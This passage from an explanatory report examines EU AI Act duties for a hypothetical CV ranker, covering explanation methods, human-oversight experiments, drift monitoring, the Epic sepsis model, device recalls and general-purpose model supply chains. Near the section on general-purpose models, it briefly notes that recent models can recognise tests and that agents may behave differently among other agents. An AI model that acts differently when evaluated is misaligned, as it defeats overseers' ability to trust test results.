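The average of the four scores is 35. Revealing the break first raises the average by 5, and revealing it after the degree lowers the average by 5, so the break's Shapley value is zero. Revealing the degree first raises the average by 10, and revealing it second doesn't change the average, so the degree's Shapley value is 5. A recruiter would conclude that the break made no difference and the degree helped, although the break alone determined her score and lowered it by ten points.

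*The Explanation Game -- Rekindled* (2025) shows how to construct such cases by changing the model's output for people quite unlike the person in question. Constructed cases prove that the problem can occur, but not how often it does. Létoffé and colleagues propose replacing the average in the formula with a logical test of whether a set of features guarantees the output. In this example the break alone guarantees a score of 40, so it would get all the credit. This test is harder to run on large models.

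The result also depends on choices that the recruiter never sees. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) explains that a tool can let the unrevealed features vary freely, or only in ways that fit the revealed ones. Suppose every CV with a career break also mentions parental leave, and the ranker uses only the break. If the features vary freely, the break gets all the credit. If they vary only in realistic combinations, the break and the leave each get half. Both answers are correct under their assumptions, so Sarpong and Commey want those assumptions published with any attribution.

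Even the way a company records age can change an explanation. Patel (2026), in *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations*, grouped age into bands while keeping the classifier fixed. Depending on the test, the SHAP attribution changed substantially in between 45% and 94% of cases, although the decision stayed the same. The order of importance hardly changed, and the top three features were typically the same. It is therefore safer to tell a recruiter that age was among the main factors than that it lowered the applicant's score by six points. *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation* (2025) notes that a high SHAP value for age or race may raise legal concerns. A company could conceivably weaken that warning sign by choosing different age bands.

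Different tools often disagree as well. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5 (1 means the same order, and 0 means no relation). LIME, a common alternative to SHAP, varies one case slightly many times and fits a simple model to the results. In *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026), a study of credit risk, SHAP and LIME shared eight of their ten most important features, but the feature LIME ranked first, owning a home outright, ranked eleventh under SHAP. Averaging the two rankings would produce a third that neither method supports.

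Some disagreement between explanations is legitimate. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) applied SHAP to different types of model that made the same predictions, and the attributions differed. Each attribution may be correct, because models can reach the same answer in different ways. This is still awkward for a rejected applicant, because the company could swap one model for another and change the stated reasons without changing who gets an interview.

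Attributions seem most useful to engineers looking for hazards, since a large value for career breaks is a good reason to investigate. For a single applicant, it is simpler to delete the break from her CV and run the ranker again. In the example above, this would show the missing ten points.

### Do explanations help people reject wrong advice?

Even a perfectly faithful explanation helps only if it changes what the recruiter does. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, a systematic review of more than 300 effect sizes, found that on average neither explanations nor displays of the AI's confidence affected how well people and AI worked together. It recommends that researchers study other factors instead, such as the type of task and how people and AI divide the work.

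Individual experiments have found that explanations help. In *Investigating the role of AI explanations in lay individuals’ comprehension* (Genc, Ahsen and Zhang, 2025), 4,302 people classified radiology reports as normal or abnormal, and explanations improved their performance. The review *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* describes a study in which explanations made clinicians better overall at accepting correct recommendations and rejecting incorrect ones. The review also links over-reliance to explanations that clinicians found highly reassuring.

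However, overall performance can improve even as people get worse at catching errors. In the *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) experiment, the AI's advice was right in 75% of trials. Some participants saw only the overall advice, while others also saw explanations and separate advice based on each type of data.

| | Overall advice only | With explanations and separate advice |
|---|---|---|
| Followed correct advice | 67.8% | 77.4% |
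| Rejected wrong advice | 43.8% | 35.4% |
| Right response overall | 61.8% | 66.9% |

The extra information made people follow the AI more often, whether it was right or wrong. This raised their overall score because the AI was usually right. A participant who followed every recommendation would have scored 75%. But people also caught fewer of the AI's errors, which is what an overseer is there to do.

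### The arithmetic of oversight

Whether a reviewer does more good than harm depends on how many errors she catches and how many correct decisions she overturns. Suppose a system makes N decisions, E of them wrong. The reviewer catches a share c of the errors and wrongly overturns a share w of the correct decisions. The number of errors left is

E × (1 − c) + (N − E) × w

If a system makes 10,000 decisions and 500 are wrong, a reviewer who catches 60% of the errors leaves 200. If she also overturns 2% of the 9,500 correct decisions, she adds 190, for a total of 390 errors.

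| Errors caught | Correct decisions overturned | Errors left (500 without review) |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.5% | 98 |
| 60% | 2% | 390 |
| 38% | 2% | 500 |
| 30% | 2% | 540 |
| 60% | 3.2% | 504 |
| 60% | 5% | 675 |

Review has no net benefit when the number of errors reviewers correct, c × E, equals the number of correct decisions they wrongly overturn, w × (N − E), and it does harm when they overturn more than they correct. Correct decisions outnumber errors by 19 to 1 here, so if reviewers catch 60% of errors, review becomes harmful once they overturn more than about 3.2% of correct decisions.

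A reviewer who reduces the errors of one system can increase those of a more accurate one. Suppose the developer cuts the errors from 500 to 100 in 10,000 cases. A reviewer who corrects 60% of errors but wrongly changes 2% of correct decisions then removes 60 errors and adds 198, leaving 238. She adds more errors than she removes whenever the system is wrong in fewer than about 3.2% of cases. The company can reduce this problem by sending her only the doubtful cases, where errors are more common.

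Participants in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* made more errors than they would have by accepting every recommendation. Of every 1,000 recommendations, 250 were wrong. Participants made 382 errors per 1,000 decisions when they saw only the overall advice, and 331 when they also saw the extra information.

These sums treat all errors as equally bad. If each of the 300 errors a reviewer catches would have done twice as much harm as a wrongly overturned decision, she would still be worth having at an overturning rate of 5%. For the ranker, this might mean comparing the harm of denying a qualified applicant an interview with the harm of giving one to an unqualified applicant.

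### An experiment with recruiters and bankers

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested human oversight with 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*). Earlier, 528 members of the public had played the applicants, adding up numbers for five minutes and deciding how much of a small loan to repay. Each professional then chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs, and earned more if the person hired had solved more sums or the borrower had repaid more.

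About a third of the professionals decided alone. Another third got advice from a "generic" AI that used gender and nationality, favouring men and Germans. The rest got advice from a "fair" AI that used neither. The researchers told users which AI they had, and the screen showed a grade for each characteristic, so users of the generic AI could see that it gave men extra credit.

This openness did not make the professionals more selective. *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025), the longer account, reports that even when the AI strongly favored one applicant, professionals chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. They followed the fair AI no more often than the generic one, and they rated the two as equally fair.

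The recruiters ignored so much of the advice that they gained little or nothing from it. The applicants they chose without AI had solved 59.1 sums on average, and those they chose with either version of the AI had solved 59.9. If the recruiters had always followed the advice, the average would have been 64.8 with the generic AI and 61.2 with the fair AI. The AI's real advantage may be smaller, because the researchers did not test the models on a separate set of applicants.

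The advice still influenced discrimination. Without AI, the professionals tended to favour women and Germans. The fair AI removed the gender gap but not the preference for Germans, and the generic AI made the professionals choose Italians less often. The generic AI's effect on gender is less clear. The conference paper describes an overall shift to discrimination against women, whereas the detailed results in the longer report show less bias against men, and a clear bias against women among male professionals.

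Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that the professionals showed algorithm aversion, a reluctance to follow software, rather than automation bias. That fits the 55% figure, but the generic AI's preferences still affected decisions. Adding up numbers for a few euros is also very different from a real job, and recruiters may take a recommendation more seriously when it comes from software their employer has bought. In follow-up interviews, 13 participants generally put their company's interests above their own view of fairness and asked for clearer guidance on when to override the AI.

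### Experiments in medicine

Doctors in several experiments were much more inclined to follow wrong advice. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review, calls a study by Dratsch and colleagues the clearest experimental estimate. In that study, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

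| Radiologists' experience | Rated correctly with correct advice | Rated correctly with wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

If these readers reviewed the 10,000 decisions above and overturned 2% of the correct ones, the very experienced group would reduce the 500 errors to 463, and the inexperienced group would increase them to 591. The real effect may be smaller, since the researchers deliberately built the readers' trust in a system that was then wrong in 30% of cases.

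Other studies also found that incorrect AI advice can mislead clinicians, though their figures are less dramatic. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* cites a trial in which 40 clinicians looked for torn knee ligaments on scans, and attributes 45.5% of the errors they made with AI assistance to automation bias. In *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*, dermatologists classified 24 images, first alone and then with AI. Their accuracy rose by 3% with correct advice and fell by 7% with incorrect advice. In *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, a pilot study mostly of nurses, participants trusted incorrect recommendations less but still accepted half of them.

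*Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* also reports a sign of over-reliance in simulated consultations where the AI made suggestions while physicians were still gathering information. But a physician who agrees with a wrong answer from the AI is not always showing automation bias, because the physician might have made the same mistake unaided.

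Experienced overseers may catch more errors, since *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* finds that experts are less likely to follow incorrect advice. But they may also reject more good advice. In *Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence*, examiners disregarded correct AI indications in nearly 16% of all cases, and experienced examiners were especially likely to change to a wrong decision. A reviewer who overturned 16% of the 9,500 correct decisions would create 1,520 errors, three times as many as there were to catch.

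### Can better design help?

Defenders of human oversight can reply that these experiments tested poorly designed oversight. People do sometimes correct software well. Researchers writing in The Parliament Magazine mention British child welfare experts who corrected incorrect algorithmic advice. In the researchers' own experiment, however, participants did not learn to ignore poor recommendations, even after an explanation and several rounds of practice.

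The ranker could hide its score until the recruiter has made her own decision. *Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming*, which tested people on matching faces, cites preliminary evidence that this reduces over-reliance. But *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching* tried three ways of delaying the advice, and none significantly improved overall performance. People who could choose whether to see the advice asked for it when they were unsure, and then followed it more often, whether it was right or wrong. When they didn't ask, they avoided some of the AI's errors but missed some of its correct answers.

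The best result from showing users a model's uncertainty comes from a 2026 trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. Seventy-two physicians assessed six invented cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1. The researchers had put serious errors into three of the six recommendations. The control group saw only the advice. The treatment group also saw the model's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, a traffic light that combined the ratings of three other language models. The treatment group scored 7.6 percentage points higher, with a plausible range of 1.4 to 13.9.

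That is a worthwhile gain, though the trial cannot separate the effect of the benchmark figure from that of the traffic light. The light works only if the other models detect the error. If all three make the same mistake, the physician gets a green light for a wrong diagnosis. Errors are also rarer in normal use than in this trial, so the light would have fewer to catch.

**Training and warnings.** NEJM Clinician reports a trial with 44 physicians who had all completed a 20-hour course on AI. About 70% consulted ChatGPT, and those who received advice with deliberate errors reasoned significantly worse than those who received error-free advice. Training did not make them immune to the errors, but the trial had no untrained group, so it may still have helped. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (2026) found that a simple warning reduced how much of an AI's bias people adopted.

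*Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* also links over-reliance to time pressure. At three minutes each, reading all 1,000 CVs for a vacancy would take 50 hours, and few employers would pay for that. Reading the 150 nearest the cutoff would take seven and a half hours. The company could have the ranker select those CVs and could limit how many a recruiter can approve in an hour, although this would not guarantee that the recruiter reads them.

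The company could test its recruiters by planting invented applicants whose correct treatment it knows, just as airport scanners sometimes show staff a fictitious weapon to check that they are paying attention. If a recruiter catches 60 of 100 planted errors, her true catch rate is probably between 50% and 70%. Wrongful overturning is rarer, so measuring it takes more cases. If she overturns 20 of 1,000 correct decisions, the true rate is probably between about 1% and 3%, and the top of that range is just below the break-even point of 3.2%. Planted cases also make errors more common, which may keep her alert, but there is little evidence on how large that effect would be in hiring.

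The researchers in The Parliament Magazine wanted the AI Act to require tests of human oversight, but Article 14 does not explicitly mention them. The checks that Buscemi and colleagues propose for Article 14 confirm only that safeguards exist, so the ranker could pass even if the recruiter approves every recommendation without reading it. A provider that wants to show its system can be "effectively overseen" would do better to measure the two rates in a trial with typical recruiters and publish them in the instructions.

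### The draft standard on logging

The draft standard prEN 18229-1 of May 2026 will not define how well a human overseer must perform. It is the first part of CEN-CENELEC's AI trustworthiness framework and covers logging, with short chapters on technical documentation and instructions for use. It has no chapter on explanations or on the performance of human overseers. Publication is planned for 30 May 2027, about six months before the duties begin for the ranker.

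Under the draft, the provider decides which events the system must record and keeps reassessing that choice. The records should help people analyse hazardous situations, detect substantial modifications, monitor the product after sale and let deployers follow its operation. If a harm is irreversible, the provider must design the system so that its logs last until someone can identify the harm and trace it. For remote biometric identification, the draft also covers records of the people who reviewed a match.

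The ranker's logs could record each score, whether the recruiter opened the CV, how long she spent on it and whether she changed the outcome. An employer who saw that she had approved 400 rejections in ten minutes would know that she had not read the CVs. If she overturned 3% of the recommendations, the employer could not tell from the log alone whether those were the mistaken ones. To find out, somebody would have to assess a sample of the same applicants independently.

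## Can risks be kept down after release?

Developers can only partly keep risks down after release. They can usually tell when a system starts to receive different inputs, but they are slow to notice that its answers have become wrong, because they learn the right answers late or never. Repairs are also risky, because retraining a system fixes some old mistakes and introduces new ones.

### Logs, monitoring and incident reports

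According to the European Commission's *Article 12*, the automatic logs that the AI Act requires should reveal risks and substantial changes to the system, and help the provider and deployer monitor it. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that the usual logs of inputs, outputs and errors are not enough when people and AI work together, because many failures come from breakdowns in delegation and oversight.

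Providers and deployers must keep the logs they control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months. The minimum is too short for the applicant ranker. If an employer keeps logs for only six months and reviews new staff after a year, it will have deleted the record of why it invited someone to interview by the time it finds out how well she does the job.

Article 72 requires the provider to "actively and systematically" collect and analyse performance data from deployers or other sources, and to follow a written monitoring plan. The company would be wise to set out the employers' part in this monitoring in its contracts. According to the European Commission's *Article 72*, the Commission must publish guidance and a template for the plan by 2 September 2027, three months before the high-risk requirements start to apply to the ranker.

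If a system causes a serious incident, the European Commission's *Article 73* requires the provider to tell the national authorities, generally within 15 days of the provider or deployer becoming aware of it. The limit is 10 days for a death, and two days for a widespread infringement or a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. The article requires makers of medical devices to report only breaches of fundamental rights.

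The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) cites a recruitment system that excludes candidates by ethnicity or gender as an example of a reportable incident. It also counts a significant drop in accuracy as a malfunction, which becomes reportable if it leads to serious harm. But infringements of fundamental rights are reportable only if they interfere significantly with those rights "on a large scale". The ranker's penalty for career breaks might qualify. If it causes ten qualified women to miss out on an interview at each of 400 vacancies a year, 4,000 interviews are lost, though no employer sees more than ten per vacancy.

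The deadline runs from the day somebody becomes aware of the incident, so a company that never compares men's and women's results may never have to report anything. The Act's main protection against that is the duty to collect data actively. Artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73* page dates the reporting duty from 2 August 2026, and the site's *Article 12* page dates the logging duty for systems like the ranker from 2 December 2027. On those dates, though, providers have to report incidents 16 months before they have to build the logs that would help them find any.

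### Two kinds of change

Let x be an application and y whether the applicant is qualified. The chance of meeting a particular combination of the two is

P(x, y) = P(x) × P(y | x)

and either factor can change after release.

If P(x) changes, the system receives a different mix of inputs. An employer that starts to recruit senior staff will attract applicants with longer careers, but it can still infer as much about an applicant from a given CV as before.

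If P(y | x) changes, which engineers usually call concept drift, the same input implies a different probability of the outcome. Suppose a professional body makes its exam much easier. The same share of applicants holds the certificate, but only 40% of holders are qualified, down from 70%. Concept drift tends to do more damage because the ranker keeps ranking certificate holders higher and the applications look no different.

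Many real changes do both, such as when applicants start polishing their letters with a chatbot. The company can prepare for some of these changes by making the system more robust before release, but it can't simulate an exam reform that nobody has announced.

### One drift test, step by step

A common test for changed inputs is the population stability index (PSI), which banks have long used to check credit scores. The company divides an input into bands and compares each band's share in the test data (e) with its share in recent applications (a):

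PSI = sum over the bands of (a − e) × ln(a/e)

By a rule of thumb, a total below 0.1 means little change and a total above 0.25 means a large one. Suppose the company tests years of experience on a month's applications, about 33,000 of them:

| Years of experience | Test data | This month | (a − e) × ln(a/e) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 2 | 40% | 20% | 0.139 |
| 2 to 5 | 30% | 25% | 0.009 |
| 5 to 10 | 20% | 30% | 0.041 |
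| Over 10 | 10% | 25% | 0.137 |
| Total | | | 0.326 |

The alarm goes off, and an engineer spends a day finding out that it was false. A large customer has begun to fill senior posts, and the ranker works as well for these as ever.

The easier exam triggers no alarm. The share of applicants with the certificate is the same as before, so the PSI for certificates is zero, regardless of what the certificate now shows about an applicant.

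The test can also miss a serious fault in the inputs if the fault affects few people. Suppose a new CV template hides the dates from the reader, only people over 60 use it, and the ranker treats them all as having less than two years' experience. They make up 1% of applicants, so the share of applicants in the top band falls from 10% to 9% and the share in the bottom band rises from 40% to 41%. The PSI is 0.0013, far below the alarm level, even though the ranker misreads the careers of 4,000 people a year.

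The company could replace the rule of thumb with a test of statistical significance, which would catch this case. With 33,000 applications, though, the test would also flag almost any other change. If one percentage point of applicants moves from the lowest band to the next, the standard chi-squared statistic is about 19, above the 7.8 threshold for significance. False alarms also add up across tests. If the company monitors 40 independent inputs and each test has a 5% chance of a false alarm, it will get at least one in 87% of months.

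Testing each group separately helps when the groups are large enough. An employer with 3,000 applications a month gets about 30 from people over 60, and with so few people split across four bands, the PSI averages about 0.1 by chance alone. A narrow check works better for a group this small. The company already knows that its CV reader has trouble with dates, so it can count the CVs with missing or impossible dates in each age group. Such a check only catches faults that somebody has thought of.

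### Outcomes that never arrive

The company has to know which applicants were qualified to detect a change in the relation between applications and ability. Employers learn this only about people they interview or hire, because they never see how rejected applicants would have performed.

In the usual vacancy, 120 of the 1,000 applicants are qualified and the ranker puts 72 of them in the top 100. Suppose the next pool contains 160 qualified people, many with an unfamiliar kind of training, and the ranker again finds 72. The employer still interviews 100 people and is happy with 72 of them, so precision stays at 72%. But recall drops from 60% to 45%, and the number of qualified people turned away rises from 48 to 88.

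One remedy is to keep checking a random sample of the applicants the ranker rejects. Suppose employers give five of the 100 interviews for each vacancy to applicants drawn at random from below the cutoff. Over three months and 100 vacancies, that makes 500 interviews. About 27 of these people would be qualified if the ranker misses 48 qualified applicants per vacancy, and about 49 if it misses 88, a clear enough difference to act on. If half of the people who lose those five places were qualified, employers would interview about two fewer qualified applicants per vacancy, which many would refuse to do. Having recruiters read the sampled CVs, as in the trial before release, would avoid this loss but measure only the recruiters' opinions.

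Other outcomes are available, but only later. If employers judge new staff after a year, the ranker will have scored another 400,000 applications before those judgments provide any evidence about the easier exam. Interview results come within weeks and can give an early sign, though interviewers can be prejudiced too.

### Feedback loops

When developers retrain a ranker on recent data to correct for drift, they use data that the ranker has partly shaped. Suppose that in the original records employers hired people with a career break three-quarters as often as other applicants. The ranker learns to score them slightly lower. Because the employer invites only the top 100 applicants, this small difference in scores leads to a large difference in invitations. The employer invites 10.5% of applicants without a break and 5.5% of those with one.

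Even if employers then treat all interviewees alike, the new records will show people with a career break being hired about half as often as others. A ranker retrained on those records will score those people even lower, and a test on the same records will count its mistakes as correct.

The random interviews would help here too. The company can leave applicants whom nobody interviewed out of the training data and give more weight to those who got a random place. With five random places for 900 people, each person chosen represents 180 applicants. The company should also record which outcomes the ranker influenced, or nobody will be able to tell them apart from the others later.

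Medicine has the same problem in reverse. If a model's warning leads a doctor to treat a patient in time, the illness never develops. The warning then appears in the hospital's data as a false alarm, and a model retrained on that data learns to treat the warning signs as harmless.

### The Epic sepsis model

The best-known failure after release involved a model that scored patients' risk of developing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Epic, the largest American supplier of hospital record software, sold the model, and hundreds of hospitals used it. In 2021 Andrew Wong, Karandeep Singh and colleagues at the University of Michigan published an independent test of it in *JAMA Internal Medicine*, based on 38,455 hospital stays from 2018 and 2019.

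Sepsis developed in 2,552 of the stays. The model raised an alert in 6,971 stays, or 18% of them all, but only 843 of those involved sepsis. It missed the other 1,709 sepsis cases, two-thirds of the 2,552. It scored a patient who developed sepsis higher than one who did not 63% of the time. Epic had reported figures between 76% and 83% in its own documents. Epic objected that the test left out the tuning a hospital should do before using the model.

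The Michigan hospital had already switched the alerts off in April 2020, because the first wave of Covid-19 patients set off so many false ones. Across 24 American hospitals, the share of patients with an alert on a given day rose from 9% to 21%. Nurses noticed the change, and a drift test on the inputs would have caught it easily.

Epic overhauled the model in 2022. It changed the definition of sepsis used in training and advised hospitals to train the new version on their own patients before using it. In 2024 another Michigan team found a more basic flaw in the original version. Some of its apparent skill depended on doctors already suspecting sepsis, because its inputs included signs of that suspicion, such as orders for tests. On predictions made before doctors had acted, it did about as well as a coin toss. A hospital could have monitored the model's overall accuracy for years without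 noticing the flaw, because the accuracy would have looked respectable even if the predictions came too late to be useful.

### Recalls of AI medical devices

Among AI systems, medical devices have the longest public record after release, mainly because the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) publishes authorisations, recalls and reports of harm. In an FDA recall, the maker often corrects the device where it is instead of removing it.

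| | Lee and colleagues | Ren and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Devices studied | 950 | 903 |
| Devices recalled | 60 (6.3%) | 43 (4.8%) |
| Records searched up to | November 2024 | August 2024 |
| Speed of recall | 43% of recall events within a year of clearance | Median of 458 days after authorisation |

In *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025) counted 182 recall events for 60 devices. Diagnostic or measurement errors caused 109 of them. The share of recalls within the first year was about double that for all devices cleared by the same route, which does not require makers to test a device on patients in advance. When the study ended, makers had not resolved 108 of the recalls, and 20 of those had been open for more than three years.

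Both studies link recalls to weak evidence before sale. Lee and colleagues found that devices without reported clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall. *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern in the raw figures, with 7.8% of devices that had no clinical study recalled, compared with 2.6% of those that had one. Product type may explain much of that gap, since makers recalled 12.1% of devices that combine software with hardware but only 2.1% of pure software. After adjusting for such differences, Ren and colleagues estimated a one-year recall risk of 4.9% for a typical device without a study and 3.7% for one with a study, but the plausible ranges for the two estimates overlap almost entirely.

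Their tables also show that adverse event reports and safety notices missed about half of the recalled devices. They searched the FDA's database of adverse events and the safety notices that makers had issued in 18 European countries, and only 77 of the 903 devices appeared in either. Those 77 were ten times as likely to have been recalled as the others (27% against 2.7%), so the reports are informative. But 22 of the 43 recalled devices appeared in neither source, and a regulator who watched only these two sources would have seen nothing about them.

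The reports that do exist often have too little detail to show whether the AI contributed to the problem. In 2024 Handley and colleagues read 429 FDA reports about AI devices. They judged that the AI might have contributed to the problem in 108 and could not tell in another 148. Hospitals' own checks don't make up for this. A 2025 survey in *Health Affairs* found that 61% of American hospitals with predictive models had checked the models' accuracy on local data, and 44% had checked them for bias.

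A low recall rate is therefore weak evidence of safety. A scanner that stops working is easy to report, but a program that misses slightly more tumours than last year leaves no single event to report. Little is known about whether these products help patients in the first place, as the title of *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* indicates.

### Repairing a system in use

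Under Article 20, a provider that has reason to think its system breaks the rules must immediately correct it, withdraw it from sale, disable it or recall it, as appropriate. The provider must also inform deployers.

A restriction is often the best first step because it is quick. Suppose an update to the ranker brings back its old fault with two-column CVs, so that 15 people a week lose an interview. If a repair takes eight weeks to build and test, 120 people will have lost an interview by the time it is ready. The company could instead stop scoring two-column CVs today and send them to the recruiters, who would need about an hour to read the 20 such CVs for each vacancy. It could also go back to the previous version, if it kept a copy and conditions have not changed too much since.

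After a serious incident, fixing the system quickly can conflict with the investigation. The provider must inform the authorities before changing the system in a way that could affect a later analysis of the causes. The Commission's draft guidance gives software updates, overwritten training data and modified logs as examples. The provider should save a copy of everything, send an incomplete first report, which Article 73 allows, and then make the change.

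Retraining is slower and less predictable. Suppose the old ranker makes 76 errors on 1,000 applicants and the new one makes 70, so accuracy rises from 92.4% to 93.0%. The new version may have fixed 46 of the old errors and made 40 new ones. If most of those 40 are people with foreign degrees, the company has improved accuracy but created a discrimination problem. It could find the problem by comparing the two versions' results for each applicant, but not by comparing the totals.

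The old test results also stop applying when the reader changes. To show that the reader garbles fewer than 0.5% of CVs from people over 60, the company must test it on 598 of them and find none garbled. If the company changes the reader four times a year and wants fresh CVs each time, it needs 2,392 a year, more than half of all the CVs its customers receive from this group.

### When a change requires a new assessment

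A high-risk system that has been substantially modified legally counts as a new system, and the provider must put it through conformity assessment again. According to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 43*, this applies even if the current deployer continues to use it. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), from the Brussels think tank CERRE, defines a substantial modification as a change that the provider did not foresee or plan in the first assessment and that either affects compliance with the high-risk requirements or alters the intended purpose.

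CERRE applies this to a hiring tool much like the ranker. If an employer starts using the tool to assess staff for promotion, feeds it attendance records and adds video analysis, the modification is very likely substantial, and the employer becomes the provider. Ordinary changes are harder to classify. The employer might retrain the tool on the past twelve months of applications, with small shifts between demographic groups, or lower the shortlist cutoff in the settings. Either change can alter the risk, even though lowering the cutoff involves no new code or data.

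Changes that the provider planned and documented at the start do not count as substantial modifications. The FDA has a similar arrangement for medical AI, called the predetermined change control plan. The maker describes the changes it intends to make, how it will test each one and what could go wrong. If the FDA agrees, the maker can make those changes later without a new application.

For the ranker, a plan might allow retraining every three months on the past year's applications. The new version would replace the old one only if recall stays above 58%, the gap between men and women stays below five points, and no tracked group does clearly worse than before. Limits like these matter because, as CERRE points out, the provider has "a strategic choice" in how broadly it draws up the first assessment. A plan that specified only "periodic retraining to improve performance" would cover almost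 anything. CERRE, whose project had support or input from Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft, wants the Commission to publish examples of changes on each side of the line and, where feasible, numerical thresholds.

Even a good plan covers only one product. CERRE describes a hospital where one system rates patients' risk before surgery and another uses that rating to decide how readily to raise an alarm on the ward. The first system's provider recalibrates it as the plan allows, and its ratings become more accurate for elderly patients. The second system's provider validated it on the old ratings, so its alarms may get worse even though nobody has changed that system. Article 72 requires providers to analyse such interactions "where relevant", but the first provider may not know that the second system exists.

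## What changes when the system is built on a general-purpose model?

A company that builds a high-risk system on somebody else's general-purpose model has the same duties as one that trains its own model, but fewer ways to meet them. It can reduce harm by limiting what the model reads, writes and does, but it can't correct the model's original training. Its tests are also weaker evidence, because recent models can often recognise a test, and an agent that behaves well alone may not do so among other agents.

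Suppose the software company replaces the scorer it trained on 50,000 applications with a large language model that it rents over the internet. The model reads each CV with the job description and returns a score from 0 to 100.

### Who is the provider?

The company is still the provider of the ranker. The firm that developed the model has separate duties, which concern only the model. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) describes the ranker and the model as two regulatory objects, often with different owners. A business that trains a model further (fine-tuning) takes on a model provider's duties only in exceptional cases, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. The Commission's 2025 guidelines suggest a threshold of one third of the computing power used to train the original model, and fine-tuning on the company's 50,000 CVs would use far less.

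Another firm often comes between the developer of a high-risk system and the provider of the underlying model. *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (Schnurr, 2026) gives the example of Microsoft's Copilot, a general-purpose system that uses OpenAI's GPT models. A company that built its ranker on Copilot would have a contract with Microsoft and perhaps none with OpenAI.

Someone can also create a high-risk system without developing any software. If an employer uploads 1,000 CVs to a general office assistant and asks for the best 100, the employer would become the provider under the European Commission's *Article 25*. It would then have to produce a risk management system and a conformity assessment, which few personnel departments could do.

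However, the assistant's supplier may already be the provider. Under the European Commission's draft guidelines, if a supplier presents a system as broadly applicable and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, those uses count as part of its intended purpose. The supplier must state any limits clearly and concretely in all its materials. Whether the supplier or the employer is responsible could therefore depend on the wording of the supplier's website.

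*Boiling the Frog* (2026), a safety benchmark for AI agents, argues that the Commission's approach to linked systems could make all general-purpose models high-risk. That seems too broad, because the Commission assesses linked systems together, and a model alone is not a system. The paper is more convincing when it argues that if an employee uses a general-purpose agent to filter job applications, somebody must be the provider of a high-risk system.

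### What the model's supplier must hand over

The European Commission's *Article 53* requires model suppliers to give builders enough documentation to understand the model's capabilities and limitations and to meet their own duties. The European Commission's *Annex XII* sets the minimum content of that documentation, including the model's intended tasks, release date, architecture and number of parameters, the format and maximum size of its inputs, and the type and origin of its training data.

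That list does not include test results. The supplier must document how it evaluated the model, but it has to share that document only with the authorities, and only if they ask. The company would learn how long a CV the model can accept, but might not learn how often the model misreads a date. The company could argue that nobody can understand a model's limitations without error rates, and that the list is only a minimum. The supplier could reply that its test results are trade secrets, which Article 53 also protects.

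Article 25(4) offers a second way to get this information. The provider of a high-risk system and its suppliers must agree in writing on the information, technical access and other help the provider needs to comply. The 2026 amendment explicitly added AI models to the list of supplies covered. Article 25(4) doesn't specify what the agreement must contain, so Schnurr proposes a list. On accuracy, for example, a supplier might disclose how performance varies between kinds of input, what could make performance deteriorate, how the supplier ran its tests, and when it releases updates. A small software company may struggle to get all of this from a supplier with thousands of larger customers.

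Schnurr would also narrow the duty to suppliers that have a direct contract with the provider about the high-risk system, and would let suppliers rule out high-risk uses unless they knew of such a use and had accepted it. This is reasonable for a web search service that an agent calls once, since the service may not know that the agent exists. But Article 25(4) does not let suppliers rule out high-risk uses, and a model supplier that did so would leave the builder without the information it needs. Schnurr's paper belongs to the same industry-supported CERRE series as the work on substantial modification discussed earlier.

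The rules for open-source models are odd. A supplier that publishes its model under an open-source licence does not owe builders the Article 53 documentation, unless the model is so capable that it poses "systemic risk". But Article 25(4) requires a written agreement between suppliers and builders of high-risk systems, and it exempts only open-source tools and components "other than general-purpose AI models". A supplier could therefore owe nobody the standard documentation but still owe a written agreement to every builder of a high-risk system who downloads its model, including builders it has never heard of.

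Suppliers of models with systemic risk must also assess and reduce those risks. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) describes the voluntary code of practice that most directly explains how. Under the code, suppliers must always assess four dangers: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. They must also look for other systemic risks, but the company should not assume that anybody has checked how the model treats career breaks.

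### What the builder loses

Several of the measures described in earlier sections depend on having access to the model.

| Measure | With the company's own model | With a rented model |
|---|---|---|
| Correct the training data | Can reweigh the 50,000 applications | Can learn the type and origin of the data, but not change them |
| Change the model's internal numbers | Can penalise unfair gaps during training | Can only fine-tune, if the supplier offers it |
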